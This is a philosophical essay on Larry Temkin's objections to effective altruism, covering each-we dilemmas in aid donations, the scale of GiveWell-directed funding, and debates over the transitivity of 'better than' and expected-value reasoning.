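A vaccination campaign might fail unless two charities each pay half its cost. If neither pays, neither can improve matters alone, though both would prefer that both pay. They can solve this by talking to each other, because once both plan to pay, each is doing the best it can individually. Talking would not help the rescuers at the reservoir if they accept the Disperse Additional Burdens View, because each would still produce the better outcome by keeping her watch on, even if all the others agreed to take theirs off.

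### Adding up a million donations

MacAskill argues that Temkin's each-we dilemma does not follow from Deaton's worry without two further claims. The first is that the harms of a single donation add up to more than its benefits. The second is that many small harms can never outweigh a few large ones. He rejects the second because it conflicts with Anonymity, and says that the evidence about GiveWell's recommended charities counts against the first. If each donation does more good than harm in total, then so do a million of them.

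In the reservoir case the first claim is true by stipulation. Nobody has shown that it is true of bednets, but if it were, the harm would be hard to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that a donation saves a child who lives another 60 years in a country of 50 million people. If the same donation took the equivalent of 40 seconds of life from every citizen, it would do more harm than good. No trial could detect a loss that small. Even 60,000 such donations would take only about four weeks from each citizen.

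This supports Temkin's argument less than it might seem to. Benefits can be just as hard to see. For example, children who survive malaria may grow up to pay taxes and demand more from their government. In such a case, a donor who adds up harms and benefits would have made a mistake about the facts rather than faced a dilemma. If she learned about the 40 seconds, she would give her money to something else.

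MacAskill admits that there could be a dilemma of another kind, if the benefits of donations add up while their harms multiply. He knows of no evidence that they do, and Temkin offers none. Invented numbers can at least show what would follow. Let each donation do 10,000 units of good, and let the total harm be the square of the number of donations:

| Donations | Total benefit | Total harm | Net result | Harm added by the last donation |
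|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 9,999 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 50 million | 25 million | 25 million | 9,999 |
| 8,000 | 80 million | 64 million | 16 million | 15,999 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 100 million | 0 | 19,999 |
| 12,000 | 120 million | 144 million | −24 million | 23,999 |

The first donation does almost pure good, and the total becomes negative only after the 10,000th. But donations start making things worse at the 5,001st, which adds 10,001 units of harm and 10,000 of benefit. A donor who asks what her own donation adds to those already made will therefore stop when the total is highest. A donor who looks at the average result so far could keep giving well past that point, because the average stays positive until the 10,000th donation.

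MacAskill's argument is weaker if the harm comes all at once, because each donation can then do good, given all the others, even though together they do great harm. Suppose each donation does 10,000 units of good, and nothing bad happens until more than 10,000 people have given, when the country's health service collapses, doing 200 million units of harm. If 12,000 people give at the same time, they do 120 million units of good, for a net loss of 80 million. None of them could have prevented this alone, because if one had kept her money, the health service would still have collapsed and 10,000 units of good would have been lost.

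This is a real each-we dilemma that doesn't depend on the Disperse Additional Burdens View. It is also a coordination failure of the kind Clark and Pummer accept. With exactly 10,000 donors, nobody could improve the result by giving or by holding back, so donors could avoid the collapse if they knew each other's plans or let a single body set the total. They would still need to know roughly where the threshold is.

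### Whether the donations are large enough to matter

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about this in 2019 under MacAskill's post about his reply to Temkin. One wrote that effective altruists could ignore unintended effects on whole systems until their donations became large. Another answered that they were "well past the point" where they could ignore such effects, since GiveWell had already directed half a billion dollars and influenced a good deal more.

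The first commenter put GiveWell's grants at about $100 million a year and compared that with the $4 billion it would cost to prevent four million child deaths a year at $1,000 each. (At GiveWell's more recent figures of $3,500 to $5,500 per life, it would cost $14 billion to $22 billion.) The critic thought the comparison irrelevant, because a badly spent $10 million could ruin a system no matter how much it would cost to fix. Foreign money might displace local expertise or let governments neglect their responsibilities, and nobody would notice the damage quickly, since health institutions take ten years or more to build. But the critic believed the good outweighed these effects.

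The critic was right that we can infer little about the size of the side effects from the size of the need, and the sums have since become much larger. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026. Most of the new money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that works with Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's commitments at $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028, including $2 billion to expand GiveWell's malaria work.

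This makes Temkin's picture of many donors, each too small to affect a government, less accurate, though it doesn't show that the grants do harm. According to Coefficient Giving (2026), which paid for most of the Congo bednet grant, ten of the country's 26 provinces would otherwise have had no funding for their next campaigns. A funder that pays for nets in a whole country chooses the total as well as the next donation, so it can't treat the combined effect as someone else's doing.

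Large funders already consider how results change as they give more. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) predicts that each extra dollar will achieve less than before, and GiveWell has lowered the standard a grant must meet from eight times its benchmark to six. Both account for benefits that shrink as the best opportunities fill up, but not for harms that grow with the total. GiveWell's allowance for displaced funding covers only part of those harms, since a government can become less responsive without cutting its budget.

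### A wider definition of effectiveness

Theodore Lechterman, in *Being Good in a World of Uncertainty*, agrees with Temkin that poverty relief can produce each-we dilemmas, but thinks the trouble may lie in how effective altruists define effectiveness. They have commonly equated it with measured impact, preferably in randomised trials, which cannot measure long-term or institutional effects. He compares this to judging a diet of simple sugars by hour-long tests. The diet would seem excellent because it gives people energy and makes them feel satisfied, but we would conclude that it was never effective, rather than that our reasons to eat effectively conflict with our reasons to stay healthy.

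Lechterman therefore wants donors to judge charities by their effects on a country's development as well as on health. A charity with outstanding health results would sometimes, but not always, deserve support despite worries about institutions. Since nobody yet knows how to make these comparisons well, he suggests that the best use of money now may be research into how to make them. He also mentions treating foreign projects as temporary demonstrations that local authorities later take over. The $165 million Health Aid Transition Fund, which Coefficient Giving announced in September 2026, has a related purpose. It will advise governments on which donor-funded health programmes to keep as aid falls.

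MacAskill could accept most of this, since he also thinks donors should count every benefit and harm. He disagrees with Lechterman mainly about how likely the unmeasured harms are. A wider definition would also help with harms that grow faster than donations, if researchers can find them early enough. It would not help in Uhuru's case, because she already knows exactly how much harm the battery will do and to how many people. If she accepts the Disperse Additional Burdens View, she will still dive in with her watch on.

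## Whether "better than" is transitive and expected value a sound guide

Clark and Pummer's proof assumes that every outcome has a fixed degree of goodness. Temkin had questioned that assumption long before he wrote about aid, most fully in his 2012 book *Rethinking the Good*. He relies there mainly on the spectrum argument, which he credits to the philosopher Stuart Rachels.

### From severe pain to an itch

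Suppose someone must suffer either a year of severe pain or three years of pain that is 1 per cent less intense. Nearly everyone would choose the single year. They would also choose those three years over nine years of pain that is 1 per cent milder again, and so on down the line:

| Steps taken | Intensity (first pain = 100) | Duration in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 99 | 3 |
| 2 | 98 | 9 |
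| 10 | 90 | 59,049 |
| 100 | 37 | about 5 × 10^47 |
| 459 | just under 1 | about 10^219 |

If each pain in a series is better than the next, transitivity implies that the first is better than the last. A year of severe pain would then be better than something like a very long itch, which most people find absurd.

Temkin's own version, in *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste* (2014), compares two years of torture, which the victim later forgets, with one extra mosquito bite a month throughout a very long life. He polled about forty people at a lecture. All preferred a shorter pain to a slightly milder one that lasted several times as long, and all but one preferred the mosquito bites to the torture. He estimates that over 95 per cent of the thousands of people he has asked give the same answers.

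The argument also works with numbers of people, so it doesn't depend on intuitions about a life of 10^219 years, which one might distrust. In a review of *Rethinking the Good*, Kraut retells a case that starts with ten people who are very seriously depressed six days a week. Next come fifty people who are slightly less depressed, five days a week. The series ends with an enormous population who feel "pretty down" once a month.

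Three claims conflict. The first is that "better than" is transitive. The second is that a large enough increase in duration, or in the number of people affected, outweighs a slight drop in intensity. The third is that no amount of very mild suffering is worse than a certain amount of severe suffering. Temkin used to conclude that transitivity fails. He now thinks this was too strong, and says only that one of the claims must be given up, though he is reluctant to give up any of them.

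Giving up transitivity would make it harder to choose among several options. Someone choosing between seven cars can compare two, keep the better one, compare it with the next car, and so on, reaching an answer after six comparisons. This only works if no discarded car is better than the final choice. A donor who compares charities two at a time relies on the same assumption.

### How the standard could change

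Temkin uses the Essentially Comparative View to explain how transitivity could fail. We roughly multiply intensity by duration when we compare neighbouring pains, but when we compare the first pain with the last, we give intensity much more weight and hardly count extra years of itching. If both ways of judging are correct for their own comparisons, the first pain can be better than the second, the second better than the third, and so on, while the last is better than the first. This cannot happen on the Internal Aspects View, because each pain has a single score.

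Kraut finds the idea natural. He imagines a league of three baseball teams in which A always beats B because of its pitching, B always beats C because of its batting, and C always beats A because of its strategy. If we judge each pair by who wins, every team is better than one rival and worse than the other. Two teams still cannot each be better than the other, because each pair is judged by one standard. In his reply to Horta (2014), who defends the Internal Aspects View, Temkin (2014) likewise says that his explanation does not affect such basic claims.

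Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that value can depend on the alternatives without making "better than" intransitive. For example, how good a meal is may depend on what else was on the menu, but each dish on any one menu could still have a single value, and the dishes would rank in order. Temkin needs the stronger claim that the standard for comparing options changes from pair to pair within the same set. In *Sources of Transitivity*, Munoz finds a gap in the argument for transitivity, since fixed scores make "better than" transitive only if the ranking of the scores is itself transitive.

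### Three defences of transitivity

*Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, by Clark and Pummer, cites Michael Huemer, Jacob Nebel and Pummer's own earlier work for the case against Temkin's view of goodness. Pummer advocates effective altruism. Huemer and Nebel are defending a claim about value, and are part of this exchange because the paper cites them.

Huemer, in a 2013 essay on Temkin's book, holds that "better" means "having a higher degree of goodness", which would make transitivity true by definition. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) add evidence from ordinary speech. It sounds much like a contradiction to say that the soup is better than the salad and the salad better than the dessert, but that the soup isn't better than the dessert. Temkin had already answered this kind of argument. He grants that people may use "better" in a sense that is transitive by definition, but he is asking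 what we have most reason to prefer, and he doesn't think the meaning of a word can settle that.

Huemer also has an argument that does not depend on definitions. He uses a hundred pains, but four are enough. Suppose each is worse than the one before, yet the first is worse than the fourth. Suffering the second and fourth then seems worse than suffering the first and third, because the second is worse than the first and the fourth is worse than the third. But suffering the first and third also seems worse than suffering the second and fourth, because the third is worse than the second and the first is worse than the fourth. The two pairs cannot each be worse than the other. Temkin could reply that comparing the members of the pairs one at a time doesn't settle which pair is worse, but he would then give up another very plausible principle.

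Huemer's own solution is to accept that enough mild pain is worse than torture. He thinks that we judge such cases by how strongly we recoil from them, and that our feelings don't grow in proportion to the numbers. A billion years of discomfort does not feel a thousand times worse than a million years. This psychological explanation is plausible and gives a reason to distrust the judgement about the itch, but it doesn't show that the judgement is false.

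Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, describes a series of lives that mix pleasure and pain. The first life contains about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony. At each step, the pleasure is slightly more intense but lasts half as long, while the pain is slightly milder but lasts twice as long. The last life contains three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of mild pain. By the reasoning in Temkin's spectrum, each life is worse than the one before, yet the last is better than the first.

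People who reason this way should also think that the first life is bad and the last one good. Nebel adds the principle that anything worse than something bad is also bad. If the first life is bad, so is the second, and so on to the last, which was supposed to be good. Someone who keeps all of Temkin's comparisons must reject this principle or say that nothing is good or bad.

Temkin had discussed a similar principle in his book, using the example of hairiness. A head might gain many hairs, and so become hairier, but no longer count as hairy because of a slight change in how the hairs are spread. Nebel finds this hard to believe, since whatever makes one head hairier than another should also affect whether it is hairy. He adds that nobody could want one outcome, prefer a second to it, and not want the second.

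Nebel's argument is strongest if some lives are bad in themselves, not just by comparison. If "bad" only means "worse than a neutral life", his principle that any life worse than a bad one is also bad is a special case of transitivity, with the neutral life as the third item. Temkin can then reject it for the same reasons as the general rule. It would still be hard to accept that a life worse than a bad one might not be bad.

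Pummer compares every pain in the series with the first one. Three years of torture are worse than two. If enough extra time can make up for a slight drop in intensity, then some longer period of slightly milder pain is also worse than two years of torture, and so is some still longer period of pain a little milder than that. Repeating this step leads, without assuming transitivity, to the conclusion that enough mild pain is worse than the torture.

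If Temkin says that the standard changes as the pains grow further apart, then at some step a slight drop in intensity must take us from a pain that would be worse than the torture if it lasted long enough to one that would not be, however long it lasted. Temkin keeps the second of his three claims because it seems wrong for a slight drop in intensity to outweigh any difference in duration. He faces that result even if he gives up transitivity, and this seems to me the most damaging point in the exchange.

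Pummer concludes from this that the spectrum argument gives at most a weak reason to reject transitivity, though he agrees with Temkin that we must still give up something very plausible. He thinks his own version of the argument is a sorites, the puzzle in which removing one hair at a time never seems to make a man bald, but grants that the original isn't. Kraut agrees with Temkin that it isn't, while Nebel tentatively suggests that the original rests on the same kind of mistake as a sorites does.

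Temkin's long reply to critics, *Rethinking Rethinking the Good* (2015), responds to four other philosophers and came out before Nebel's and Pummer's articles. Temkin did know Nebel's argument, since he cited a 2012 draft of it and Nebel thanks him for "many hours of discussion". In the reply, Temkin maintains that the Essentially Comparative View allows genuine comparisons, discusses what his work implies for the sorites, and reconsiders some of his earlier responses to Parfit. He also stresses how much we would have to give up to keep transitivity, and warns against choosing too early between plausible but conflicting views.

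### Exploitation by a series of trades

Huemer also uses a practical argument called the money pump. Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and owns A. A trader lets her swap A for C for a dollar, then C for B for another dollar, and then B for A for a third. She now owns A again but has three dollars less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

Kraut thinks the trader can refuse to keep paying. Pummer also rejects this kind of argument, so on this point an effective altruist sides with Temkin against Huemer. But if the trader stops after the second trade, she keeps B even though she thinks A is worth another dollar. This is an awkward result for how she should trade, but it doesn't show that one of the three options must be best.

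It is also unclear how often real choices form such a circle. Temkin once had to choose between an $800 fireplace for his den, an $1,100 one that would also heat his study, and no fireplace. The $1,100 fireplace seemed worth the extra $300, and the $800 one seemed better than none, but having none seemed better than spending $1,100 on something he would rarely use. Kraut suspects that Temkin just didn't know how much he would enjoy a fireplace. Kraut adds that people who cannot rank their options by the best standard can use a second-best one.

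Donors who choose between GiveWell's top charities are unlikely to face a circle of this kind, since GiveWell gives a cost per life saved for each. Temkin's worry applies more to donors who weigh a few deaths against slight benefits to millions.

### A dollar against everything

Economists usually defend expected utility theory, of which expected value is a special case, by deriving it from several axioms, including transitivity and continuity. Under continuity, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B.

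Temkin questioned this in 2001 with a series of incomes that starts above $1 million and falls to zero a dollar at a time. A small risk of losing a dollar seems worth taking for a large enough chance of gaining one. But a rich person might reasonably refuse to risk losing everything for one more dollar, however small the risk. Temkin argued that these judgements conflict if we accept transitivity and a principle of substitution, which says that swapping a prize in a lottery for an equally good one leaves the lottery equally good.

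Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, found that Temkin's proof was circular, because he had assumed that a lottery's value is its expected utility, which already implies continuity in every case. They then gave a better proof. Suppose there are five outcomes, from a (the best) to e (the worst), and that b is as good as some gamble between a and c, c is as good as one between b and d, and d is as good as one between c and e. Replacing c and then d with their equivalent gambles makes b as good as a compound gamble whose best outcome is a and whose worst is e. If each gamble has even odds, the chance of e is one in eight. With a million steps the chance would be tiny but still above zero, so the rich person would have to accept some risk of ruin for a dollar.

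The same proof shows that Temkin's case doesn't require giving up transitivity in particular. One could instead reject substitution, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call "notoriously controversial", or deny that small steps can lead from comfort to disaster. They distrust the judgement about small losses, which they think leads to a sorites paradox, and call giving up transitivity "a desperate measure".

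Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's article predates the effective altruism movement and does not defend it. An effective altruist who accepts every axiom has to say that a small enough risk of ruin is worth taking for a dollar. This is less strange than it sounds, since people cross busy streets to save money on their shopping. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that the question is whether someone who refused such a risk would be unreasonable.

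### Double or nothing with the world

The risks are much larger in Cowen's bet, which offers a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's population and a 49 per cent chance of losing everyone. On Marginal Revolution, he contrasted Temkin with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then a major donor to the movement, who, he wrote, "seems to want to" play. Someone who judges the bet by expected population should accept every round. After twenty rounds, the expected population is about 49 per cent higher than at the start, but the chance that anyone is still alive is about one in 700,000. The expected population is higher only because, if people did survive, there would be more than a million times as many as there are now.

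People can refuse to play Cowen's game without giving up transitivity. They might think that a second eight billion people would add less value than losing the first eight billion would destroy, or that extinction would also cost all future generations. The game is a problem for expected value only if value keeps growing in proportion to the number of people.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

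Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) that the problem is more general. Beckstead is Temkin's former student, and Teruji Thomas worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They imagine a dying man who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives him ten years with a probability of 0.999, then one for a hundred years with a probability 0.1 per cent lower, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, his ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than a one in 10^21 chance of working, and he dies that night.

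There are three possible verdicts. On a reckless theory, the last ticket is better than the first, because a gamble with any chance of winning, however small, is better than any sure reward if its finite prize is large enough. A timid theory implies that at some point he may turn down a slightly riskier ticket however large its prize. On a non-transitive theory, every trade can be an improvement even though the last ticket isn't better than the first. The argument resembles Temkin's spectrum, but its steps reduce probability, which is easier to measure than the intensity of pain.

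Expected value theory is reckless unless there is a limit to how good things can be. According to Beckstead and Thomas, the best-supported versions of utilitarianism set no limit on the value of creating good lives. They show that reckless theories conflict with very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and rank any chance of an infinite reward above every guaranteed finite one. Someone who thinks a reckless theory might be true, and who handles that uncertainty by maximizing expected utility, must be reckless too.

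Timidity is no easier to accept. If value has an upper limit, how much a new life adds may depend on how much good there has already been, including in places and times we can't affect. A timid person must also be extremely averse to some risks. The same problem arises for suffering, where an upper limit is harder to believe in because further years of misery don't seem to matter less and less.

Hayden Wilkinson accepts recklessness in "In Defence of Fanaticism" (2022), where he calls nearly the same view "fanaticism". He imagines a donor who can either prevent one death with malaria nets or fund research that has a minute chance of letting blissful lives continue almost without end in the distant future. He thinks the research is the better choice if that future could be good enough. He argues that those who disagree must sometimes refuse very attractive trade-offs, and may have to study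 ancient Egypt to decide which charity to support. Huemer raises the same objection to limits on value. Wilkinson adds that they may reject the long shot now even though they know they would choose it whatever they learned about the past.

Neither article is a reply to Temkin. Beckstead and Thomas leave discussion of the non-transitive option to his book, and note that the book's argument about probability works quite differently from theirs. They allow that their paradox could support non-transitivity, but are not inclined to accept that conclusion. Wilkinson's argument from attractive trade-offs uses transitivity to link a series of small steps, so Temkin could accept every step and still reject the conclusion. He would then have to explain how to choose among the devil's tickets when each is better than the one before and the last is almost worthless.

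Some readers have taken the options that Beckstead and Thomas reject. When Francis summarised their article on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter denied transitivity, citing three dice that can be numbered so that the first usually beats the second, the second the third, and the third the first. But "usually beats" isn't the same as "better than", and all three dice can have the same average roll. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), would rather set decision theory aside when it leads to paradox. That is reasonable for someone who can rely on ordinary judgement, but people who compare bednets with the distant future need some way to decide when to do so.

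Temkin's arguments still have a small place in this work. *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism* discusses a 2025 collection of essays on longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is a moral priority. The paper notes that contributors cite *Rethinking the Good* but do not examine its spectrum cases in depth, although those cases matter most for comparing vast populations. It also draws on Ruth Chang's view that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. Nebel had argued that this view would not solve the problem raised by his combined spectrum, because a life that is comparable to a bad one and no better than it must also be bad.

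Little of this affects the case for bednets, which does not depend on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. A timid donor and a reckless one could both choose nets over a less effective health programme. They disagree about spending the same money on a long shot, where ordinary judgement gives expected value much less support.
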